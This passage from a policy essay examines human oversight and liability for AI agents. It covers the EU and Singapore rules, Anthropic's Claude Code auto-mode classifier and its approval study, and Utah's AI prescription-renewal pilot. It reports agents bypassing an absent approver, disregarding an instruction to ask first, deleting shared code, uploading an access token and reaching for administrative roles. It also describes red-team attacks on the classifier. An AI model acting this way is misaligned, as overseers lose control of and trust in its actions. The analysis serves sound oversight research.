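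Some members replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so their unpredictable behaviour was foreseeable. Taken literally, this would make every harm caused by an agent foreseeable, and foreseeability would no longer limit liability. More specific evidence would be a better basis for judging foreseeability. The group heard of a real agent that had fixed a bug but needed the head of engineering to authorise the change. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way to release the fix without him. A developer that knows of such incidents can foresee that an agent may go around an absent approver, even if it can't foresee a break-in. Foreseeability should therefore become easier to prove as similar incidents accumulate.

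Causation is also hard to prove. If the agent's written reasoning is accurate, a better instruction from Alice would have made no difference, because the agent had registered her instruction and disregarded it. But written reasoning does not always reflect what caused an action. A claimant might need training data, system logs and proprietary code, and the companies she is suing hold much of this evidence.

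### Who answers for the break-in

Alice had the authority to stop the agent but was asleep. Y had a more practical opportunity to stop it. IMDA's revised framework recommends denying an action by default when the human supervisor is unreachable. Alice's safeguard was a sentence in a prompt, which the agent could weigh against the risk of missing the class. The agent could not have done that with a block that Y enforced outside the model. However, the block would have had to detect that the break-in needed approval, which is difficult when an agent can click on anything.

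Z must explain the leak to its customers and will probably need Y's help. Z and the customers also bear their own losses unless they can prove a claim. If every claim fails, the law gives Y little reason to change its product, although losing users might give it one.

The working group considered strict liability, which would let victims claim against any of a defined set of companies. Those companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Supporters thought this would spare victims the technical dispute and encourage better safeguards. Others objected that the liability would be open-ended and would treat a company that tested its agent carefully the same as one that did not. Possible compromises included capping damages and restricting strict liability to high-risk uses, but the IMDA paper recommends none of them. The EU has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which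 covers defective AI systems placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

The AI Act's oversight duties would not have protected Z. Booking a class is not a high-risk use, and someone who uses AI for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act.

### The two regimes applied to one job

The European Union and Singapore can be compared more closely on recruitment, because the AI Act lists it as high-risk and IMDA describes an example. X0PA, a software company, sells agents that screen and rank job applicants. Human recruiters see the system's scores and reasons, then decide whom to shortlist and whom to select. X0PA trains the recruiters to expect certain mistakes from the system, such as misreading an unconventional career.

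| | EU AI Act | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees | People the deployer assigns, with competence, training, authority and support | People the organisation chooses, with the expertise to evaluate the agent's actions |
| When | Throughout use, usually without approval of each action | At checkpoints before significant actions, with automated monitoring in between |
| What counts as adequate | The overseer can understand, override and stop the system, in proportion to the risk | Audits show that approvals remain effective over time |
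| Force | Binding from December 2027 for recruitment, with fines | Voluntary |

Singapore is more demanding about human involvement in individual decisions. X0PA's recruiters decide who gets the job, whereas an overseer who monitors the rankings and can intervene could satisfy Article 14. The EU places stricter duties on the employer, which breaks the law if it assigns an untrained recruiter, even if she never makes a mistake. Neither regime sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of decisions per person. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on both articles, which could set such limits.

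### Does an oversight rule protect anyone?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that oversight mandates can legitimise flawed systems and shift the blame for their errors to the overseer. Suppose an agent that ranks job applicants systematically undervalues people who have taken years off to raise children. An employer might reject the agent if it had to run unsupervised, but buys it because a recruiter will check the rankings. The recruiter sees 200 rankings a day and rarely has grounds to question one. When an applicant complains, the employer can say that a trained human made the decision.

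*Delegation Without Living Governance* (Rohde, 2026) describes a similar problem in AI-supported cyber operations, as an illustration rather than a documented case. People choose the targets and approve each escalation, so they are formally responsible, but they approve summaries without understanding what the system is doing.

The criticism applies only partly to the AI Act. Its other articles require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, examine their data for bias and achieve appropriate accuracy, even when a human oversees the system. Article 26 also requires the employer to find and support a competent overseer. The criticism applies more to Singapore's framework, which names the people who oversee agents as accountable alongside the organisation. An employer could use that to blame a recruiter even though the employer had set the recruiter's workload.

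A stricter definition of oversight would make this harder. Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that oversight is meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before it causes harm. Alice had only the authority. The clerk who approved the forged invoice also had authority, but not enough information or time. On this definition, neither of them was overseeing the agent, whatever their roles were called in the company's procedures.

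Artzt and deVadoss would also attach legal duties to the organisation's choice to let an agent act without prior review. This addresses the complaint about blame better than the one about legitimacy. A recruiter with an hour for each applicant might still accept a biased ranking, because each ranking can look reasonable on its own. The bias would show up only when someone compared the results for hundreds of applicants, which is a job for whoever tests the system, not for the person who approves its decisions one at a time.

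## Coding agents and the automated check that took over routine approvals

Singapore's framework calls for people to approve an agent's riskier actions, and suggests ways to check whether they still read what they approve. Anthropic has measured this in software development. Its coding agent, Claude Code, edits a programmer's files and runs commands on her computer. Until August 2026, it asked her permission by default before each file change or command. A second AI model now makes most of those decisions. Anthropic defends the change with an experiment in which people approved about six out of every seven dangerous commands.

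### From the user's approval to a second model's

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes "approval fatigue," in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users were accepting 93% of requests, and some switched the requests off entirely, which left them with no protection. Anthropic's internal incident log shows what an unsupervised agent can do. One agent deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a production database (one that a live service depends on). Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeager agents that tried to help but went further than the user intended.

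The alternative is called auto mode. A separate model, the classifier, reviews an action before it runs and compares it with what the user asked for. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Harmless steps such as reading a file need no review. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. According to Anthropic's current product documentation, *permission modes*, an action that requires review by the company's server also does not run if the server returns no verdict. That is a firmer safeguard than Alice's instruction to ask first in Singapore's hypothetical case.

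Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a preview for one business plan, and all users could choose it from 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on several plans, including those for individuals and small teams. Anthropic later made it the default for programmers' interactive sessions on every plan, although organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start with manual approval. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on the plans for individuals and teams. Automated approval is therefore spreading beyond programming. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode.

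### One dangerous command in each session

The main evidence is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

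The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People's catch rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two cells of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

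| | Person caught it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a company used both the classifier and a person, and stopped any command that either flagged, it would catch 943 commands instead of the classifier's 937, raising the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Catching those six extra commands would require someone to answer every request in all 1,053 sessions. Adding the classifier to a person's review would raise the number caught from 143 to 943.

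The classifier and the human reviewers also tended to miss the same commands. If their errors had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, rather than 6. The numbers are small, but the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too. If so, a second opinion from a tired reviewer would help least with the commands that the classifier missed, which is where the company most needed one.

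The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's March tests partly address this problem. An earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, or about 40.

### How far the result can be trusted

Anthropic designed and published the study, and it sells the product. It also benefits if people stop interrupting the agent, because among its business customers, auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review before they join the shared code). No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison between people and the classifier.

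In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on his weblog, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests do not make people behave safely, but notes that the classifier still let through 11% of the commands. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's other claims, particularly that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test this, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a less favourable test, which found that the classifier missed a large share of risky actions when it was unclear what the user had permitted. This second-hand account deserves less weight than the original research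 would.

A more serious problem is that the testers were not working on their own code. Unlike a paid tester, a programmer who could lose a month of work, or her job, has a reason to read the request. Phan's case for human orchestration depends on that reason, which the experiment left out. The result is good evidence about how repetition affects attention, but weaker evidence about how well people review when they have something to lose.

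Data from real use fills part of this gap. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only data from accounts that had agreed to share it. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

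These people did have something to lose, and the manual sessions still had worse outcomes. However, auto mode was optional at the time rather than randomly assigned, and the people who chose it may have been more skilled or doing safer work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag. If they flagged auto mode sessions for more trivial reasons, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode prevented nothing.

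Users also often let commands run without approving each one. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without a permission request, and many of these rules were very broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off. Anthropic claims that auto mode is at least as safe as what typical users do, which is an easier standard to meet than careful review.

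The classifier did less well on real work in the March tests, where it missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 overeager actions that agents had attempted in employees' sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly determined that the user had agreed to the action.

### Why people may judge plans better than commands

By August, users were approving 97% of individual requests. Like a clerk's low override rate, this figure alone doesn't show whether they review carefully, because most requests are for safe, routine commands. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

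A plan might get more attention because it arrives before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about what she wants, and because one plan covers dozens of commands. It also describes the work in terms she understands better. A shop owner may not know what a particular deletion command does, but she knows whether she wants last year's orders removed.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 15% of sessions ended in verified success, compared with 28–33% when the user was rated intermediate or better.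 A model made all of these classifications from the transcripts, including the ratings of expertise.

The rejection rate does not show that people catch dangerous plans. Users can reject a plan and tell the agent what to change, so many rejections may be ordinary disagreements about design. Nobody in Anthropic's experiment faced a plan with a dangerous step. Until someone tests this, the figures show that people engage with plans but only suggest that they judge them well.

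A good plan also cannot cover what an agent does when something goes wrong. In one of Anthropic's internal examples, Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. A person reviewing either plan would have found nothing to object to, but auto mode stopped both actions.

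This suggests an arrangement in which the person approves the plan and the classifier checks whether each action stays within what she asked for. Claude Code already offers this, since a user who accepts a plan can have auto mode carry it out. It partly meets the condition that an agent's actions should be checked against information the agent did not supply. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot argue it into approving an action. However, the classifier is still a model from the same company, and it cannot confirm facts with outside sources, for example by phoning a supplier.

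### High-stakes changes to live systems

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though people did much worse than the classifier in an experiment. The reason is that auto mode, as Anthropic conceded in its March article, is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

The experiment measured people who were clicking through a stream of mostly harmless requests. Changes to a production database are rarer, and the engineer who reviews one can take her time, ask a colleague and confirm that a backup exists. A programmer can usually recover an earlier version of a file, so missing one dangerous command in nine may be tolerable when only files are at risk, but it would not be for commands that erase customers' records.

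Anthropic's advice is sensible, but its experiment does not test that advice. Even at the start of a session, the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands, so being fresh is not enough. Engineers also need more time and better information when they review, and their organisation has to arrange this. One way is to write rules that make the agent request approval for particular actions, even in auto mode, which is close to Singapore's checkpoints.

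### More finished work than people can read

If people stop approving commands, it is natural for them to review the finished work instead. Two customers Anthropic describes, Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, run agents in auto mode and have engineers review the resulting pull requests. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. But agents can produce pull requests faster than people can read them.

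*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in ten months. By then the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

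The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

Reviewers seem to have taken AI-written code at least as seriously as other code, but they had too much of it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They also attracted slightly more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging.

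Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and don't show how easy the code will be to maintain. They studied one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and paid for unlimited use of it.

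Public code shows a similar pattern, with complications. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. In the typical comparison, the share of pull requests with a human review was about eight percentage points lower when there were signs of AI use, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. Among the contributors it calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI cannot explain all of the difference. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review. It also found that such pull requests went through faster and with less scrutiny when they came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when they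 came from core members.

Auto mode therefore moves human judgement to a stage that is already overloaded. He and colleagues recommend that companies plan review capacity as carefully as output, decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer, and track the code that nobody reads any more. Tracking unread code matters most for accountability, because someone who has to explain a failure needs to know whether anyone looked at the code.

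### Who answers for an action the classifier allowed

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to free up storage space, and the agent deletes a folder of customer records. The classifier allowed the deletion because it treated her request as permission.

At the moment of deletion, only the classifier could have stopped it, unless the programmer happened to be watching. Her firm and Anthropic both had better opportunities to prevent it earlier. The firm could have kept the agent away from customer records or written a rule that made it ask before deleting anything. Anthropic could have made the classifier stricter about what counts as permission.

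The programmer must explain to her employer what she asked for and which settings she used, and the firm must explain the loss to its customers. Neither can say why the classifier let the command through. Anthropic may not be able to explain much either, because in the design it described in March, the classifier reasons step by step only about actions that a quick first pass has flagged. It writes no reasons for an action that clears the first pass.

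Under manual approval, the programmer would have authorised the deletion with her own click, and everyone would have known whom to ask about it. In the experiment, 910 of the 1,053 testers approved their command, which suggests that she would seldom have judged a command before approving it. Her firm therefore loses little protection without the click, but it loses an easy way to assign responsibility. It could instead name the person who decides which mode the agents run in and what they can access. In larger organisations that would often be an administrator, who can fix the mode for everyone or turn auto mode off.

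Vonk (2026) writes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that when he switched the feature on himself, any failure was his own responsibility, but that a default also covers everyone who never thought about it. In a terminal, Claude Code announces the new default once, at the top of a session, and a user who missed that notice has hardly chosen to delegate her approvals. Anthropic made the choice for her, so it owes more of the explanation for a failure than it did when auto mode was optional.

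Her firm bears the loss first, and its contract with Anthropic may well leave the loss with the firm. Anthropic would then have a reason to improve the classifier only indirectly, because it could lose customers. A two-week trial showed that Anthropic can improve it. The AI safety company Apollo Research supplied attacks that had got past the classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, including on a set that Anthropic had never seen. The programmer who lost the records will probably be more careful with her next request, but her loss won't make anyone else more careful. A correction to the classifier affects everyone who uses it, as does any remaining mistake.

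## Medicine, with and without a doctor's signature

A doctor's approval ought to protect people better than a programmer's click in Claude Code, because a doctor can lose the right to practice over a bad decision. Utah is testing whether an AI system can renew prescriptions without a doctor making the decision, although a doctor's name may still appear on them.

### What a licence adds to a signature

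A doctor who signs a careless prescription can be sued if it injures a patient, and a court will compare her conduct with that of a competent doctor. Her insurer or employer may pay the damages. Her licensing board can also discipline her or bar her from practice, whether or not the patient sues, and neither her insurer nor her employer can restore her licence.

People disagree about how much judgement a doctor's signature represents. In a letter to state officials, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires a doctor to reassess the dose, the side effects, any new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Doctronic, the company running Utah's pilot, claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, or after a standard set of questions. Each has an interest in its own description, but both may be accurate, because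 the board is describing what doctors should do and Doctronic is describing what busy doctors often do.

### Whether doctors catch bad advice

Automation bias can lead a doctor to follow a wrong suggestion, or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it. This can happen even if she isn't lazy. If the advice is usually right, checking it usually turns up nothing, so she learns to check less.

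Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, used a randomised trial to measure this bias in physicians who use ChatGPT. They asked 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. One group saw unaltered recommendations, while the other saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

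Those averages differ by 11.6 percentage points. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint that reports the results, also gives a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Both figures average over all six cases, but the second group received flawed advice on only three. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three cases, the unadjusted loss on the flawed ones was about 23 points.

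The trial was small, and because every physician had access to AI advice, it cannot show whether they would have done better without it. The cases were also written exercises, so no physician risked harming a patient or losing a licence, a weakness the trial shares with Anthropic's experiment on programmers. Doctors facing those risks might have checked more. The risks would give them a reason to be careful, but wouldn't help them identify which recommendations were wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint on a later trial with 72 physicians, describes the goal as matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. But a doctor often has to scrutinise the advice before she knows how accurate it is.

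### Where future overseers will come from

Checking AI advice also takes skill, which doctors may lose as they rely on AI. Phan takes this worry from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about industrial plants. Engineers there automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the system and take over when it failed. They had installed the automation because it did the job better than the operator, yet they expected the operator to notice when it was doing the job badly. People are poor at watching for rare events, and when an out-of-practice operator has to take over, the situation will probably be unusual and difficult.

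A study of colonoscopy suggests that doctors can lose skill quickly after they start working with AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in about 28% of procedures before the centres introduced it and about 22% afterwards.

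The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. Even if the whole drop reflects lost skill, patients may still benefit overall if doctors with AI find more than doctors ever found alone. That would be a good reason to use the AI, but not to rely on the doctor as an independent check, because catching what the AI missed takes much the same skill as finding adenomas without it.

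Bainbridge pointed out that the operators of her day had learned their skills by running plants manually, and that later generations would lack that experience. The doctors who now review AI prescriptions also trained by making such decisions themselves. A hospital that wants competent reviewers in twenty years has to let some junior doctors do work that an AI could do faster. It has little reason to pay for this if it can hire doctors that another hospital has trained.

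Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar use an economic model to describe a related problem in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). In the model, good decisions need both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. A person who works out her own case also adds a little to the shared knowledge, but she ignores this benefit to others when she decides how much effort to make. AI advice about her case gives her less reason to make that effort. Fewer people then add to the shared knowledge, which can eventually collapse even though the advice on individual cases remains good. Past a certain point, more accurate AI can make everyone worse off.

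A doctor who works out why a patient reacted badly to two drugs may tell colleagues or publish the case. If she instead accepts an AI's suggestion to change one of the drugs, the patient may do just as well, but nobody else learns anything. This loss of shared knowledge is a theoretical result, and it depends on how much AI replaces human effort and how well people share what they find.

Adversarial orchestration does not train successors either. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Doctors could similarly do some colonoscopies without AI while the hospital tracks how many adenomas they find. Detection might be worse for those patients, so simulation and old cases with known results would be better where they are good enough.

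### How Utah's pilot works

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI products. Its contract with Doctronic took effect in October 2025 for 12 months and can be extended once by up to another 12 (*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The service went live around the start of 2026.

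A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label. Doctronic's AI system checks a prescription database for a more recent version, then asks about her condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests. If a renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system can authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days. It passes complicated cases to a doctor. It cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the price as $4 per renewal.

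The contract lists 192 medicines. Many are mild, such as vitamins and antihistamines, but the list also includes antidepressants, blood thinners such as apixaban, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. The state has since removed two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

Doctors withdraw from the process in stages, and Utah has used a similar design for other companies. Legion Health renews prescriptions for some psychiatric medicines. Nolla Health, whose pilot began in October 2026, goes further because its AI writes new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels.

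| | Doctor reviews before issue | Doctor reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% of prescriptions each month |

Accounts of Doctronic's stages vary. Becker's reports a first stage of 250 prescriptions for each class of medicine, not 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second stage in which the company checks only 10% of cases, whereas the contract requires doctors to review all of them. The state can amend that part of the contract in writing, so the plan may have changed. The difference matters because the second stage is the first in which patients can receive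 medicine that no doctor has approved.

### What doctors' agreement shows

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot, while doctors were still reviewing every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who judged 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

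Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, and the sample was small. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of the AI's recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. This procedure could only raise the agreement rate, because renewals the first doctor approved never went to a second doctor, who might have questioned some of them.

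The 91% figure may also understate the AI's performance. The second doctor usually thought the extra information unnecessary, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Human doctors might therefore have done no better by this measure. But automation bias would also produce high agreement. A reviewer who sees a recommendation to renew and a tidy summary of the patient's answers has the same reasons to accept it as the physicians in Qazi's trial did. Doctronic could distinguish between these explanations by having doctors decide some cases before they see the AI's recommendation, and by planting a few unsafe renewals in the queue.

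It's also unclear how good the results must be, because the contract names the agreement rate as a benchmark for the first stage but sets no minimum. Legion's doctors must agree with its AI in more than 98% of cases in the first stage and more than 99% in the second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both fall short of that. A stricter standard for psychiatric medicines is reasonable, but Doctronic's list also includes antidepressants.

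A small review can't rule out a low rate of serious errors, even if it finds none. If doctors reviewed 250 patients and found no serious error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of cases. After 1,250 patients, the limit would be about 0.24%, or one in 400. In a service intended to handle a large share of routine renewals, an error rate near that limit would injure many people.

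The state's other evidence is mildly reassuring. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after launch, reports no serious safety incidents and no disagreements between the AI and its doctors rated above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to trick the system, but the Office considered serious harm to ordinary users unlikely. It did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

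### Comparison with eye screening

Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease has better evidence behind it. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the retina and reports whether a patient needs to see a specialist. No eye doctor has to read the images first. In a trial published in 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes in primary care clinics. It detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of the rest.

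Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, so this trial also came from an interested party. But it judged the AI against diagnoses that an independent reading centre made from more detailed images, rather than by whether the company's own doctors approved its answers. The trial could therefore reveal errors that an ordinary clinician would have agreed with. A comparable test of Doctronic would follow patients and count harmful drug interactions, missed laboratory tests and hospital admissions, ideally comparing the counts with those for patients whose own doctors renewed their prescriptions.

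Eye screening is easier to test because the system answers one question about one disease. This narrow scope also makes it easier for a maker or insurer that has to pay for errors to estimate their cost. Doctronic has to assess nearly 200 medicines in patients who may take several at once. Before the pilot, its main published comparison with doctors was carried out by its own team and covered 500 urgent-care cases, not renewals. Doctronic also has no FDA authorisation. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene.

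### The licensing board's objection

The licensing board asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, although the contract provides for Doctronic's benchmark results to go to the board. The American College of Physicians also objected to any system that approves renewals without a physician's review and accountability at the time of renewal, noting that a renewal request can reveal a worsening illness. Some doctors use the expiry of a prescription to get patients in for a check-up, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*. Patients who can renew more conveniently may miss that visit.

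The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal. It also said that medical specialists had vetted the pilot before launch and that the state could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

That is a fair answer to a demand for immediate suspension, but a weak defence of the whole pilot, which is meant to find out whether the doctor can stop reviewing. A safe first stage shows that the AI and the doctor are safe together, but it is evidence about the AI alone only if the doctor made judgements independently of the AI.

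The objections had some effect. In March, the *JAMA Health Forum* commentary had objected that nobody planned an independent evaluation or a public release of the results. The state has since published results, started an independent evaluation and formed a working group with the board. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also considers whether to require the AI to have access to a patient's existing health record, and the state's slides for the board list improved requirements for records among the changes to the pilot. Nolla met the board before launching, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews.

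### A doctor's name without her decision

In its contract with Doctronic, Utah agrees not to discipline a doctor for a renewal if she was only the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A doctor who reviews a renewal does more than lend her name, so on a natural reading she could still face discipline. Her licence is therefore at risk in the first stage, when she makes a decision, but not in the third, when she usually doesn't.

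This is fairer than punishing her for a decision she never saw. But the pharmacist and the patient may still see a name that looks like an ordinary doctor's authorisation. Nolla's prescriptions also carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them. Doctronic at least has to tell pharmacists that a renewal came from an AI system. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes similar waivers of medical, pharmacy and telehealth rules for two other new pilots.

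Suppose that, in the third stage, a woman asks Doctronic for another 90 days of apixaban. Her kidneys have weakened since her last blood test, so the drug may build up in her body, but she doesn't know this and reports no change. The system renews the prescription, and she has a serious bleed.

Nobody reviewed the renewal before it reached the pharmacy. The pharmacist could have referred it to a Doctronic doctor but may have had no kidney results either. In the pilot's first stage, a reviewing doctor might have asked for a blood test, as doctors did for some of the renewals they questioned. Doctronic was best placed to prevent the harm, because it could have required a recent kidney result before any renewal of this drug. The state could have made that a condition of the pilot.

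Doctronic must explain the decision, since the named doctor did not make it. The company has promised to log every decision point and must tell the state about any harm it learns of. But the contract exempts its AI from a telehealth duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients, so the woman may need the company's cooperation or a court order to find out what happened.

She bears the injury and can sue Doctronic, because the company's contract with Utah preserves every legal remedy against it. In March Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability, but the state later listed changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among its improvements. Doctronic also says it has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, although the contract does not require this insurance. How a court would treat her claim is uncertain. In Stanford Law School's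 *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello notes that courts have not worked out such questions, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

The named doctor has no particular reason to change her conduct, and probably nothing to change. Doctronic could protect every later patient by requiring a kidney test, which disciplining one doctor could not achieve. But its commercial incentives are mixed, because each extra requirement means fewer renewals. After the first results, its co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases that reviewers thought it had referred too cautiously. That may be right for those cases, but the same adjustment could also approve a few that deserved caution.

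Utah has suggested eventually licensing AI much as it licenses physicians, with a federally evaluated training stage, a supervised "digital residency" and continuing enforcement by the state. If the state revoked such a licence, Doctronic would lose its business in Utah, though the AI itself, on Phan's account, would lose nothing it values. Revocation would also withdraw the system from all its patients at once, including those it served well. A regulator might hesitate to do that over one bad prescription renewal, and would need a lesser penalty that still mattered to the company.

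## Automated trading and the rules that replaced approval of each order

Utah is still testing whether doctors can stop approving each prescription. On stock markets, nobody approves each order, because programs send them far faster than anyone could read them. US law requires brokers to run automatic checks on every order, and the broker's chief executive must certify those checks every year. Many of these programs follow fixed instructions and are not AI agents, but the rules show how a company can be held accountable for actions that no person reviewed.

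### The market access rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. Some brokers had been letting customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier with no checks on the way, which traders called "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for this trading but might not know it was happening. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) noted that some brokers relied on their customers' assurances that suitable controls existed.

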